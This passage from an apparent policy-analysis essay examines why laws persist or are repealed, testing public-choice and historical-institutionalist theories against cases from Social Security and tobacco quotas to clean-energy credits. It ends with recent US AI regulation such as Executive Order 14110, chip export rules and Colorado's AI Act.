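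This obstacle grew with the programme, as path dependence in the narrow sense requires. In December 1942 pension insurance reached only 260,000 old people, and a government could have paid them off cheaply. Each later year of contributions added to the promises a reformer would have to honour. When President George W. Bush proposed private accounts in 2005, his plan never came to a vote in Congress. Both protections existed by then, so we can't tell from its failure how far the plan would have got if pensioners had taken no interest in politics.

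### Health insurance after 2010

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform of 2010, is a harder test, because the two parties fought over it from the start. It subsidised private insurance, required insurers to accept people who were already ill, and offered states money to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. In 2010 the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Suzanne Mettler began interviewing a panel of Americans, whom they re-interviewed every two years. Repeat interviews can show individuals changing their minds, which polls of different people can't.

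More of the survey's respondents came to think that the law had widened access to insurance. But party loyalty and distrust of government kept many who saw this benefit from coming to support the law as a whole. This finding falls between Pierson's theory and Freitas-Groff's null result, because people learned about the law's effects from experience but were slower to change their opinion of it.

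Ternullo set out to extend two studies of voting. In 2008, before the reform, Oregon used a lottery to decide which poor adults could apply for Medicaid. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that getting Medicaid raised turnout in that year's presidential election by about 7 per cent, but they found no increase in later elections up to 2010. Joshua Clinton and Michael Sances used a 2012 Supreme Court decision that let states refuse the expansion of Medicaid. Turnout rose in 2014 in counties of the states that accepted, especially where many people were eligible. By 2016 they could no longer detect that increase, though an increase in voter registration had lasted. A lottery is about as good a design as this field offers, and the Oregon result suggests a temporary rise in turnout rather than support that builds each year.

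Public opinion of the Affordable Care Act improved when repeal became likely. For most of 2013 to 2016, polls by KFF, a health-research organisation, found that more Americans disliked the law than liked it. That reversed in early 2017, when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency and had promised to repeal it. If support had grown out of seven years of adaptation, it should have climbed gradually. The timing fits better with people having stopped paying attention to what they had until they might lose it, as McKenzie's endowment effect would predict.

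Some former opponents had adapted too. John Kasich, the Republican governor of Ohio, had accepted the Medicaid expansion and then lobbied against his party's plan to undo it. In July 2017 the last repeal bill failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49, with three Republicans voting against it. Later that year Congress abolished the penalty for people without insurance, and in 2019 it repealed several taxes that had helped to pay for the reform, but it left the law's benefits in place.

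### A law that was meant to defend itself

The Inflation Reduction Act passed in August 2022 without any Republican votes. It offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories that make batteries and solar panels, and many of the credits were to last at least ten years. Its supporters hoped the money would win it defenders before Republicans could return to power. Companies announced many of the new factories in Republican-held districts, and the act paid extra for clean-energy projects in areas that had depended on coal, oil or gas.

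The plan seems to fit Coate and Morris's model, because firms that had built battery plants could be expected to fight hard to keep the credits, and they were few enough and rich enough to organise. An Oxford forecast from January 2025 counted 32 possible Republican opponents of repeal. That March, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits, and in April four Republican senators sent a similar one.

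On 3 July 2025 the House passed a bill cutting back most of the clean-energy credits by 218 votes to 214, and President Trump signed it the next day. Only two Republicans voted against it, so nearly all the signatories of the March letter voted to cut the credits they had defended. Two more defections would have defeated the bill. Of the four senators, Lisa Murkowski, John Curtis and Jerry Moran voted yes. Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, objecting mainly to its Medicaid cuts.

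| Credit | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Buying an electric car | Ended in September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and insulation | Ended in December 2025 |
| New wind and solar plants | Only for those under construction by 4 July 2026 or running by the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and battery-storage plants | Kept, shrinking from 2034 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide | Kept |
| Making components in American factories | Mostly kept; ends early for wind parts |
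| Low-carbon fuels, including ethanol | Extended by two years, to 2029 |

Public-choice writers can explain some of this table. Ethanol has long had organised support in farm states, and oil companies are among the main investors in carbon capture. But wind and solar developers were also concentrated beneficiaries with a lot of money at stake, and they lost most of their credits. The number and wealth of a rule's beneficiaries evidently weren't enough to protect it. It also mattered whether the governing party wanted their support, and the president had campaigned against wind power.

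The signatories may have voted for the bill without changing their minds about energy. Ending the credits was one item in a very large bill that also extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts, and it offset about half a trillion dollars of the bill's cost over ten years. A Republican who wanted both the tax cuts and the credits could not vote for them separately. Stigler thought that industries gain when voters have to judge a politician on many issues at once. Here, combining issues hurt an industry, because its supporters in Congress had other reasons to vote for the bill.

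The House first voted to deny the credits to wind and solar projects that did not start construction within 60 days. Republican senators from states with a lot of wind power, or with remote grids, got developers a year instead. Letters defending the credits did not save them, but they may have helped developers get the extra time.

Historical institutionalists could reply that three years was too short. Many of the factories were still plans in the summer of 2025, and a company that has only announced a plant can cancel it cheaply. Social Security had about four decades to grow before anyone seriously threatened it. This is a fair point about the factories, but a policy that needs decades to acquire defenders has to survive several changes of government without them.

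The form of the benefit probably mattered as well. Pensioners get a payment every month and know it comes from the government. The energy credits mostly went to companies through their tax returns, and workers in new battery plants get their wages from the company. Ternullo cites research by Mettler that people are much less likely to recognise government help when it comes through the tax system than when it comes through visible programmes. Car buyers did see their credit of up to $7,500, but they got it only once. People who had already bought an electric car lost nothing when the credit ended, and most of those who would have bought one in 2027 did not yet know they would.

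The 2025 law also let wind turbines already earning the credit keep it for the rest of their ten years. Owners of finished plants, who had invested the most under the old policy, therefore had little reason to defend the credit for future projects, and some may gain if fewer competitors build after them.

The difference between 2017 and 2025 supports only limited conclusions. Both bills needed a simple majority in the Senate, and three Republican senators voted against each. With 52 seats in 2017, Republicans fell one vote short of a tie; with 53 in 2025, they reached a tie, which the vice-president broke. Of the three who opposed the 2025 law, Tillis and Susan Collins of Maine gave its Medicaid cuts as a main reason, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to the extra borrowing. None of them voted no chiefly to save the energy credits. Health insurance had more committed defenders than the credits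 in both years, although its defenders also lost in 2025.

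## Do the two theories predict different routes to repeal?

The clean-energy credits of 2022 lost most of their value within three years, while Social Security has lasted about ninety years. This fits the idea that policies get harder to repeal with age, but governments have also ended rules that were forty or even seventy years old. The way such a rule ended is some evidence of what had kept it in place.

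If a rule survives because of the rents it creates, its beneficiaries can defend it for as long as those rents cover the expense. Public-choice theory then suggests four routes to repeal. Somebody may buy the beneficiaries out. The rents may shrink until they no longer justify a campaign. The beneficiaries may split because some of them would do better without the rule. Or a politician may mobilise the many people who pay for it, as in Wilson's entrepreneurial politics. The rule's age shouldn't matter much in itself. A forty-year-old licence with no rent left should be easier to abolish than a two-year-old licence with a large one.

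If a rule lasts because people have adapted to it, repeal should come in the first few years, before they have reorganised their work. After that, repeal should require something large: a shock that destroys what people have built around the rule, a government that moves everybody at once, as Sweden's did when it switched traffic to the right in 1967, or losses that build up inside the policy until those who adapted to it want to leave.

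The two theories predict some of the same routes to repeal, since a shock can also eliminate a rent. They differ most clearly over how a policy's age affects its chances of repeal and whether cash compensation is enough to secure it. A neglected rule doesn't test either theory.

### How a policy can lose its supporters

Most research on policy feedback has examined how programmes strengthen their own support. Jacobs and Weaver's *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2014) describes three ways a policy can weaken it.

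An organised group may suffer losses that it did not foresee when it accepted a policy. Suppose a policy brings a group 5 a year at a cost that starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year, whereas the firm's compliance costs in the earlier example fell as its staff learned. The group gains for four years, breaks even in the fifth and loses from the sixth. The political scientist Grace Skogstad found such a shift in European support for biofuels. Farmers, fuel makers and environmental groups backed the policy at first. Some of them turned against it once researchers understood how the crops affected land use and food prices, and the European Union reduced its support without ending it.

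The second mechanism depends on voters who dislike losses and politicians who see an advantage in pointing them out. If a reform gives 2 to each of 60 people and takes 2 from each of 40 others, the country gains 40. But if a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases, the reform produces 120 units of pleasure and 160 of pain, which an ambitious opponent can exploit. In *Unraveling from Within*, Oberlander and Weaver (2015) judged that the Affordable Care Act still had shaky political foundations five years after it passed, partly because of this sort of feedback.

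Loss aversion can protect a policy too. Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu, in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, argue that a credible threat of repeal makes people notice a policy and fear losing it, even when the parties are polarized. The rise in support for the act in 2017 fits their argument.

Party loyalties also affect how easily a policy can be repealed. In *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool*, Galvin and Thurston argue that a policy with broad support, such as Social Security, usually has supporters in both parties, while a policy closely tied to one party is more vulnerable when the other takes power. Politicians who tie a programme to their party to get credit for it may therefore make it easier to repeal.

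Jacobs and Weaver's third mechanism is a longer menu of alternatives. When a policy keeps failing, the people who lose from it have a reason to pay for research into other options, and officials who have tried small repairs may start to listen. This directly challenges the theory of increasing returns, because Pierson defines those returns relative to the alternatives. A rule can keep getting easier to live with and still lose ground if a rival arrangement improves faster. But a longer menu is useful only if it includes a workable option. The Republican attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017 fell one vote short in the Senate, partly because the party couldn't agree on a replacement that would not leave millions of people uninsured.

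A policy in trouble does not necessarily end. *Policy Feedback and Policy Change* (Jacobs and Weaver, 2010) questions the habit of treating self-reinforcing feedback as the source of stability and self-undermining feedback as the source of change. Social Security's pension fund nearly ran out of money in the early 1980s, which led to the 1983 rescue that kept the programme going.

### Change without repeal

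An opponent who can't repeal a rule may be able to change what it does. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), the political scientists Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen named several ways this happens, three of which matter most here.

Drift, which weakened New York's taxi medallions, has also eroded the American federal minimum wage. Congress set it at $7.25 an hour from July 2009 and had not raised it by 2025, by which time inflation had removed about a third of its value. Employers who wanted a lower real minimum wage needed only one friendly chamber to block increases. Jacob Hacker, whose account of health insurance Page relies on, made drift central to the study of the American welfare state. He argued that its programmes had kept their legal form while protecting people from fewer of the risks they faced.

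Layering adds something new beside the old rule. Congress never privatised Social Security, but in the 1970s it created individual, tax-favoured retirement accounts. Better-off workers came to depend less on the public pension, without anyone having to win the argument over Pierson's double payment. Layering can also strengthen the old rule, depending on what people add.

Conversion gives an existing institution a new purpose. Thelen's best-known example is an 1897 German law that let chambers of craftsmen certify skills. The government meant it to strengthen a conservative class of artisans against the socialist unions. A century later, the unions helped run the training system that grew out of the law.

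James Mahoney and Thelen suggested in 2010 that the type of change depends on how easily defenders can block amendments and how much room officials have to interpret the rule.

| | Officials have little discretion | Officials have much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block amendments** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot block amendments** | Outright replacement | Conversion |

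This weakens the prediction that an old, well-adapted rule ends only through a shock, if at all, since the rule may have been changing quietly for years. Historical institutionalists developed these ideas partly because the theory of lock-in allowed for little change of this kind.

### Buying out the tobacco farmers

American tobacco quotas closely fit Tullock's theory and are the clearest case of a government paying rent-holders to give up a rule. From the 1930s the government guaranteed a minimum price for tobacco and limited how much each farm could sell. Quotas belonged to particular farms, so a newcomer had to rent or buy one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*, the guaranteed price exceeded the cost of growing tobacco, and the difference went into quota rents and land prices.

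By 2002, 57,000 farms grew tobacco, down from about 180,000 in 1982, while 359,000 people owned quotas they did not farm. In the mid-1990s, growers of flue-cured tobacco, one of the two main types, rented two thirds of the quota they used. In 2003 that rent averaged 63 cents a pound, when the support price was about $1.69, so a policy meant to help farmers had become one of their larger expenses.

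Foreign growers undercut the guaranteed price, and demand fell. The government responded by cutting the quotas between 1997 and 2004, by 52 per cent for flue-cured tobacco and 57 per cent for burley, the other main type. Growers then bid against one another for the remaining quota, mostly with emergency aid from Congress and payments from cigarette companies rather than income from tobacco.

Quota prices suggest that owners doubted the programme would last. In Kentucky in 2001, a pound of quota rented for 62 cents a year and sold for $2.58. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the earlier formula for the price of a licence implies that buyers acted as if the quota had a 19 per cent chance of becoming worthless each year. Part of that figure probably reflects fear of further cuts rather than abolition. The Congressional Research Service takes the same prices to imply a time horizon of about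 five years.

Congress abolished the quotas and the guaranteed price in October 2004, starting with the 2005 crop. Quota owners received $7 for each pound of their 2002 quota, and active growers received $3 a pound, both in ten yearly instalments. The payments totalled about $9.6 billion, which the Congressional Research Service (2005) describes as compensation for lost rents and help with the move to a free market. An average Kentucky grower, who grew 7,500 pounds a year and owned 44 per cent of the quota he used, would have received about $46,000, and an average North Carolina grower about $239,000.

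These terms were generous. At a 5 per cent discount rate, ten instalments of 70 cents had a present value of about $5.40, more than twice what a Kentucky owner could have got by selling in 2001. Congress also based the payments on 2002 quotas, which were larger than those of 2004. Owners knew how much the reform was worth to others, and their representatives could block it.

The money came from a levy on tobacco companies of about 5 cents per packet of cigarettes. Philip Morris, the largest of them, had supported a buyout because it expected cheaper leaf. If leaf prices fell by 60 cents a pound, manufacturers would have spent about $270 million a year less on the American crop. Over ten years, that would not have covered the $10 billion levy, but the reform also ended some $2.6 billion in payments they already owed farmers, and they could raise their prices. Smokers may therefore have ended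 up paying, and they were as scattered as Olson's households.

The promise to pay was also believable, unlike the promises in Fernandez and Rodrik's model. Quota owners got contracts that they could assign to a bank in return for a lump sum, so a later Congress that stopped the payments would have had to default on the banks.

This fits the public-choice account well, since a buyer appeared, the rent was shrinking and the holders had split. These changes came within a few years of each other, so no one can say which of them would have been enough on its own. The case fits the theory of adaptation less well, because that theory would predict that seventy years of quotas made repeal very difficult. But growers could still use their barns, land and skills after the quotas ended, so much of what they had learned was how to grow tobacco rather than how to live with the rule.

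People whose livelihoods had adapted to the old pattern of farming got less. The Senate bill included $134 million in development grants for four tobacco states, but the final law left them out. Lower prices most threatened small growers with high costs, and by 2007 only about 16,000 farms still grew tobacco. Health campaigners also lost out in 2004, when Congress passed the buyout without the federal regulation of cigarettes they had hoped to get in exchange. Congress passed that regulation in 2009.

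### Airlines and trucks

Two other American reforms ended rents without compensating the people who received them. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. From 1935 the Interstate Commerce Commission did much the same for interstate trucking. Congress deregulated air travel in October 1978 and most trucking in July 1980.

The airline case fits the public-choice predictions fairly well. Airlines that couldn't compete on price competed on service, with more flights and better meals, until planes flew about half empty and most of the rent had gone into costs. In 1977 United, the largest carrier, supported reform because the board had kept it from expanding. Senator Edward Kennedy had already held hearings in 1975 that drew attention to fares. The existence of a working alternative also helped. The board had no power over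 flights within a single state, and airlines in California and Texas were already charging roughly half the regulated fare for trips of similar length.

Trucking deregulation is hard to explain with Tullock's theory. Haulage firms needed a certificate for each route and type of goods, and they could sell their certificates to one another. The economist Thomas Gale Moore estimated that the certificates were worth $2 billion to $3 billion in total in 1972. The owners had a strong trade association, and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, shared in the rent and opposed reform with them. Nancy Rose estimated that union drivers earned about 50 per cent more than non-union drivers before deregulation and less than 30 per cent more afterwards. Many owners had paid for their certificates, as in the transitional gains trap. The House nevertheless passed the reform by 367 votes to 13.

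The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), give much of the credit to reformers inside the two commissions. By the late 1970s the trucking commission had begun to approve most applications for new routes, so the hauliers could no longer keep their old rents if Congress did nothing. They came to prefer a compromise law to whatever the commission might do next.

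In a 1989 review of a decade of deregulation, Sam Peltzman also thought that trucking fitted the economic theory of regulation badly, because regulation was still producing large rents when Congress acted. Inflation had made rising prices a leading political issue, and large companies that shipped goods by road had their own reasons to organise. Derthick and Quirk stress that economists of both parties agreed the regulation was harmful, though their agreement would be irrelevant under Stigler's theory.

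In December 1980 the body that sets American accounting rules told truckers to write off the cost of their interstate rights. Congress did not buy them out, but in 1981 it let them deduct that cost from taxable income over five years. A company that had paid $1 million for its rights could save up to $460,000 in tax at the rate then in force, if it had enough taxable profit. A company that had received its rights free in the 1930s could deduct nothing. Congress thus gave partial relief to the later buyers Tullock had worried about, without having promised compensation in advance.

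The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 promised payments to employees who lost their jobs because of deregulation, but Congress never funded the payments. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, voters fear this kind of failure.

Both systems were more than forty years old, so the claim that adapted rules end early or not at all fails here unless inflation counts as the shock. Adaptation probably explains better why deregulation has lasted. Airlines reorganised their networks around large hub airports, and the law set a closing date for the board, which left no agency to recapture. Eric Patashnik, whose book *Reforms at Risk* follows what happens to reforms after they pass, said in remarks reported by the Niskanen Center that a lasting reform gives people a reason to see it through and keeps its opponents from regrouping elsewhere.

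### Should governments pay the losers?

The tobacco owners got more than the market price of their asset, while the truckers got less than half of what they had paid. Doran (2007), in *Legislative Compromise and Tax Transition Policy*, divides the arguments about compensation into an older view that favours it and a newer view that opposes it.

The older view appeals partly to fairness, since people planned their lives around the law. It also holds that compensation restrains governments. Suppose a government offers ten years of tax credits to anyone who builds a factory, then cancels them once the factories are built. Investors who expect this will not build, or will demand a bigger subsidy. Some scholars add that guaranteed compensation would stop legislators from threatening industries with harmful changes to collect contributions.

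The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow made the classic case against compensation in 1986, arguing that relief "insulates investors from the real effects of their decisions". Suppose equipment that removes a suspect gas from factory smoke costs 100. It will be worth 150 to the public if the gas proves harmful and nothing if it does not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Its average value is 75, so nobody should build it yet. If the law now rewards owners with the full 150, and the government promises to keep paying even if it repeals the rule, a firm will build at once and the country will lose 25 on average. Without the promise, the firm has to allow for the chance of repeal, as it does for the chance of a fire or a fall in demand.

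The argument applies even more strongly to rents. In the earlier example, the risk of repeal halved the price of a licence to $100,000. Buyers who expect full compensation can ignore that risk and pay $200,000. A government known to compensate therefore has to pay more when it repeals, and it gives people more reason to lobby for the licence.

Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, rejects as circular the argument that people relied on existing law. People know that laws change, he argues, and what they can reasonably expect depends on the policy towards losers that is under debate. He also asks why governments that compensate losers so rarely tax the winners. But he warns that conclusions depend on assumptions about governments, and concedes that some readers took his 1986 article as more sweeping than he meant, occasionally because of his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

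His argument is strongest when repeal responds to new facts that investors could have weighed, and weakest when a government changes the law to take advantage of investments already made. He also compares compensation with a repeal that would happen anyway. If owners can block repeal, the country may have to choose between paying them and keeping a harmful rule, and the distortion may then be worth accepting. An unexpected payment distorts little, but a government can't keep surprising people. Congress bought out peanut quotas two years before it bought out tobacco quotas.

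Doran objects to any fixed policy on compensation. Legislators use delays, exemptions for existing investments and occasional payments to win one another's votes. If a rule forced them always or never to compensate, they would bargain over the reform itself and pass weaker reforms, which favours the status quo. He also notes that compensation usually goes to people the law affects directly. If Congress ended the tax exemption on local government bonds but spared existing bonds, bondholders would be protected, but towns would pay more to borrow and specialists in such bonds would have less work. Adaptation produces many indirect losers like these, and they are hard even to list.

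### Bans on nuclear plants

From the mid-1970s, some American states restricted the building of nuclear power stations. Several allowed no new plants until the federal government had a permanent way to dispose of the waste. Since 2016, at least six have repealed or loosened their restrictions.

| State | Restriction dates from | Lifted | Scope of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 1983 | 2016 | Full |
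| Kentucky | 1984 | 2017 | Full |
| Montana | 1978 | 2021 | Full |
| West Virginia | 1996 | 2022 | Full |
| Connecticut | 1979 | 2022 | Only at the site of an existing plant |
| Illinois | 1987 | 2023 | Only for small reactors |

The restrictions were between 26 and 43 years old when legislators changed them. A simple version of the adaptation theory would have predicted that rules that old were safe. But a ban on building something gives people little to adapt to when nobody wants to build it. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s because the plants were expensive and demand for electricity had slowed. The bans affected almost nobody for most of the time they were in force, so they probably persisted through neglect.

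Public-choice writers might attribute the repeals in Kentucky and West Virginia to the decline of coal mining. Bans on nuclear plants protected the market for coal, so the mines' decline would have removed the bans' natural defender. This is plausible, but designs for smaller reactors and concern about carbon emissions also gave legislators more alternatives in those years. The sponsor of Kentucky's repeal came from Paducah, which had lost its uranium enrichment plant a few years earlier. Any of these factors could have been enough where resistance was weak.

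The waste condition is a case of drift that made a rule stricter. Legislators wrote it as a pause until the federal government solved the waste problem. The government never opened a permanent storage site, and in 2010 it set out to abandon the one it had planned in Nevada. The pause became indefinite because its end depended on a government that had no stake in ending it.

These six states are also a selected group. Roughly a dozen others still had some restriction in 2025, including California, whose 1976 law has the same waste condition. None of the six had a new commercial reactor running by 2025, so opponents have not yet lost much from repeal.

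### The guidelines on recombinant DNA

The rules on recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms, went much faster. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to hold off certain experiments, because a gut bacterium with added genes might spread disease. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued binding conditions for its grants in June 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments by presumed danger and required matching precautions, up to sealed laboratories with airlocks. They banned some experiments outright and generally limited cultures to ten litres.

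In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain most researchers used could not plausibly cause an epidemic. Government scientists then tested a worst case. They put the genes of a mouse virus into the bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. The virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. The agency relaxed the guidelines from January 1979, and a year later it moved most work with the laboratory strain to the lowest level of precaution.

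This early repeal fits the theory of adaptation, because laboratories had spent money on containment but few careers or markets yet depended on it. Public-choice theory explains it equally well, since the rules gave nobody a rent and burdened a small, articulate group. In Wilson's terms, public concern had led to rules whose costs fell on a few, and that concern was fading. Both theories predict that such rules will be repealed quickly, so the case gives no reason to prefer either.

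The design of the guidelines also mattered. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none, so the agency could revise its own guidelines on the advice of a committee. It had expected to do so when it wrote them. The historian Susan Wright gives the evidence less credit. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), she argues that the scientists who advised on the hazards had an interest in the answer, and that competition from foreign laboratories and the first biotechnology companies added to the pressure to relax the rules. The experiments on mice did provide evidence, but only about some of the risks that people had raised.

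Some parts of the system survived. Universities still have the biosafety committees that the guidelines required. The national advisory committee lost most of its original work and turned to reviewing gene therapy trials, a clear case of conversion, until the agency ended that role in 2019. Cambridge, Massachusetts, kept the ordinance it had passed in February 1977. Companies that moved there knew which permit they needed, and the city became a centre of biotechnology. The rule itself attracted some of the companies that adapted to it, while an almost identical federal burden shrank within four years.

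### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This reverses the default, much as the review of American tariffs on Chinese goods does. Suppose three bodies must agree to any new law, and each independently has an even chance of favouring a given rule. A permanent rule has a seven in eight chance of surviving, because repeal requires all three to oppose it. A rule that has expired has only a one in eight chance of returning, because all three must favour it.

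Beneficiaries have often found all three. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar has argued that expiring tax provisions give legislators regular chances to collect contributions from firms that want the provisions renewed. Officials can push just as hard for renewal. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in March 2020.

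American states have applied sunset laws to whole agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within a few years about two thirds of the states had copied it. Texas, which has kept up the practice longest, has abolished about 40 agencies and merged others. Licensing boards have survived better. In 2015, Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons searched for occupations that states had stopped licensing over the previous forty years and found eight. One was barbering in Alabama, which the state stopped licensing in 1983 and began licensing again in 2013.

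The rules that do expire tend to have scattered supporters and organised opponents. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. Polls showed that most Americans favoured renewal, but gun owners' groups strongly opposed it, and the ban lapsed in September 2004. Sunset clauses meant to clear away rents might therefore remove protections for the public more easily. These cases can't prove this, because legislators attach expiry dates mainly to laws that were controversial from the start.

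Expiry dates also affect how firms adapt to a rule. The federal tax credit for wind power, introduced in 1992, lapsed several times before Congress revived it, and in the year after each lapse turbine construction fell by about three quarters or more. As with the refrigerator makers, what firms build depends on how long they expect the rule to last. A believable end date makes repeal easier, but it also makes the rule less useful while it is in force.

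### The routes and the cases

| Route | Theory that predicts it | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody buys out the holders | Public choice | Tobacco quotas, 2004 | Trucking, 1980, where holders got only later tax relief |
| Rents shrink | Public choice | Airlines, 1978; tobacco after 1997 | Trucking, which still had large rents |
| Holders split | Public choice | United's break with other airlines; tobacco growers and landlords | Trucking firms and their union, who fought together and lost |
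| A politician rouses those who pay | Public choice, in Wilson's version | Airlines; trucking, with help from large shippers | Tobacco, where a levy on the industry financed repeal |
| Early repeal, before people adapt | Historical institutionalism | Recombinant-DNA guidelines, 1979–80; clean-energy credits, 2025 | Airlines, trucking and tobacco, all over forty years old |
| Shock | Both | Inflation before the airline and trucking reforms; falling demand for tobacco | Social Security, which survived its funding crisis in 1983 |
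| Everybody switches at once | Historical institutionalism | Swedish traffic, 1967 | None of the repeals in this section needed it |
| Losses build up inside the policy | Historical institutionalism, following Jacobs and Weaver | Tobacco growers' rents; European biofuels, in part | Affordable Care Act, which kept its main benefits |
| Better alternatives appear | Historical institutionalism, following Jacobs and Weaver | Cheap flights within states; small reactors, perhaps | California's nuclear restriction, still in force |
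| Somebody notices a neglected rule | Neither | Nuclear restrictions in Wisconsin and Kentucky | Occupational licences, which mostly survive review |
| The rule expires | Neither on its own | Rifle ban, 2004 | Research tax credit; most of the expiring Patriot Act powers |
| The text stays and its effect changes | Historical institutionalism | Minimum wage; taxi medallions | Social Security, whose payments rise with prices |

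## Which AI rules have lasted so far, and which have been undone?

The first binding American rule on the most capable AI models lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to share the results of its safety tests. Reporting duties like this are the lightest form of frontier-AI regulation. The order also set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI.

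President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. The 2024 Republican platform had promised this, but he revoked the order as one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revoking order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), opens with reasons that concern inflation, diversity programmes and the border.

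### What survived the 2023 order

The reporting duty ended at once. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version with quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it. Only a few companies had to file reports, and they lost nothing when the duty ended.

The parts that governed federal agencies lasted much better. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), revoking Biden's order did not undo what agencies had already done under it. That left the details to the White House budget office, which replaced Biden's guidance with new guidance in April 2025.

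| Part of the 2023 policy | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Developers' reports on their largest training runs | Ended |
| AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the Commerce Department | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025; continued testing models |
| A chief AI officer in each agency | Kept, with a different job description |
| A council of these officers and yearly lists of AI uses | Kept |
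| Tests and impact assessments for risky uses | Kept under a single label, "high-impact AI"; deadline moved from December 2024 to April 2026 |
| Exemptions from those tests | Kept, but agencies must now disclose them |

At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024. The role has survived, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives the officers a new purpose as "change agents and AI advocates", a small case of conversion. Some of the old safeguards have become narrower. Brookings notes that the new list of high-impact uses leaves out election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent.

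These officials had posts to defend, but other explanations are at least as good. Vought (2025) notes in a footnote to the replacement guidance, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, that a 2020 law required the budget office to issue such a memo. During his first term, Trump had also ordered agencies to list their uses of AI, so his administration was partly keeping its own policy.

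### What models of revocation predict

Foster, whose work on Obama's cannabis policy was discussed earlier, has a model that predicts which executive orders survive a hostile president. In the simplest version, policy is a point on a line, starting at 0, and an order can move it by at most half a unit. Suppose an order's supporters have strength 3 and its opponents have strength 2. The difference of 1 shifts every politician's preferred policy one unit towards the supporters. Without that shift, Congress would prefer a policy one unit in the other direction, so it now prefers 0 and passes nothing. The president sides with the supporters and signs an order that moves policy half a unit their way.

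A new president who agrees with Congress then takes office. If the order has not changed either side's strength, the same pull leaves him at 0 too, and he cancels the order. But if the order has raised its supporters' strength to 3.5 and cut its opponents' to 1.5, the pull is now 2. That puts him one unit on the supporters' side, further than the order went. If the supporters had started with a strength of 4, they would have won a law from Congress in the first place and kept it.

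The model correctly predicts the repeal of Order 14110's reporting duty, which made nobody richer or better organised. It is less useful for explaining why the chief AI officers were kept, because the new administration partly wanted the work they did.

Foster also summarises work by the political scientist Sharece Thrower on which orders presidents revoke. An order is safer if the current president is politically close to the one who signed it, and if a statute clearly authorises it. Orders signed while the other party controls part of Congress also tend to last longer. Thrower's explanation is that presidents moderate such orders to avoid provoking Congress. Foster suggests that presidents with limited time may also pick policies likely to strengthen their own backers. Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed Order 14110 in October 2023, so by that measure it should have been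 relatively safe. The other two factors are consistent with its revocation, and one order can't refute a tendency.

### The export rule on AI diffusion

The Commerce Department published a rule on the "diffusion" of AI in January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency. The rule let about twenty close allies buy advanced AI chips freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and allowed almost none to countries under American arms embargoes. Companies would also have needed licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models.

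Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, criticized the rule as soon as the government announced it, and several governments in the middle group also objected. Most of the duties were to begin on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Chip makers and cloud companies had four months to prepare, and none of their exports depended on the rule yet.

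The older controls on sales to China remained, but officials loosened them through licensing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

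Export policy can also tighten again. In November 2026 the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Members of both parties in Congress were also trying to add export limits to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. A future president could not remove that ban alone, which is partly why it appeals to lawmakers who distrust the current president's licensing decisions.

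### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the clearest case of a statute that its opponents undid. It covered the use of AI in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing, rather than frontier AI. From 1 February 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was to require developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users would also have to run a risk-management programme and complete impact assessments.

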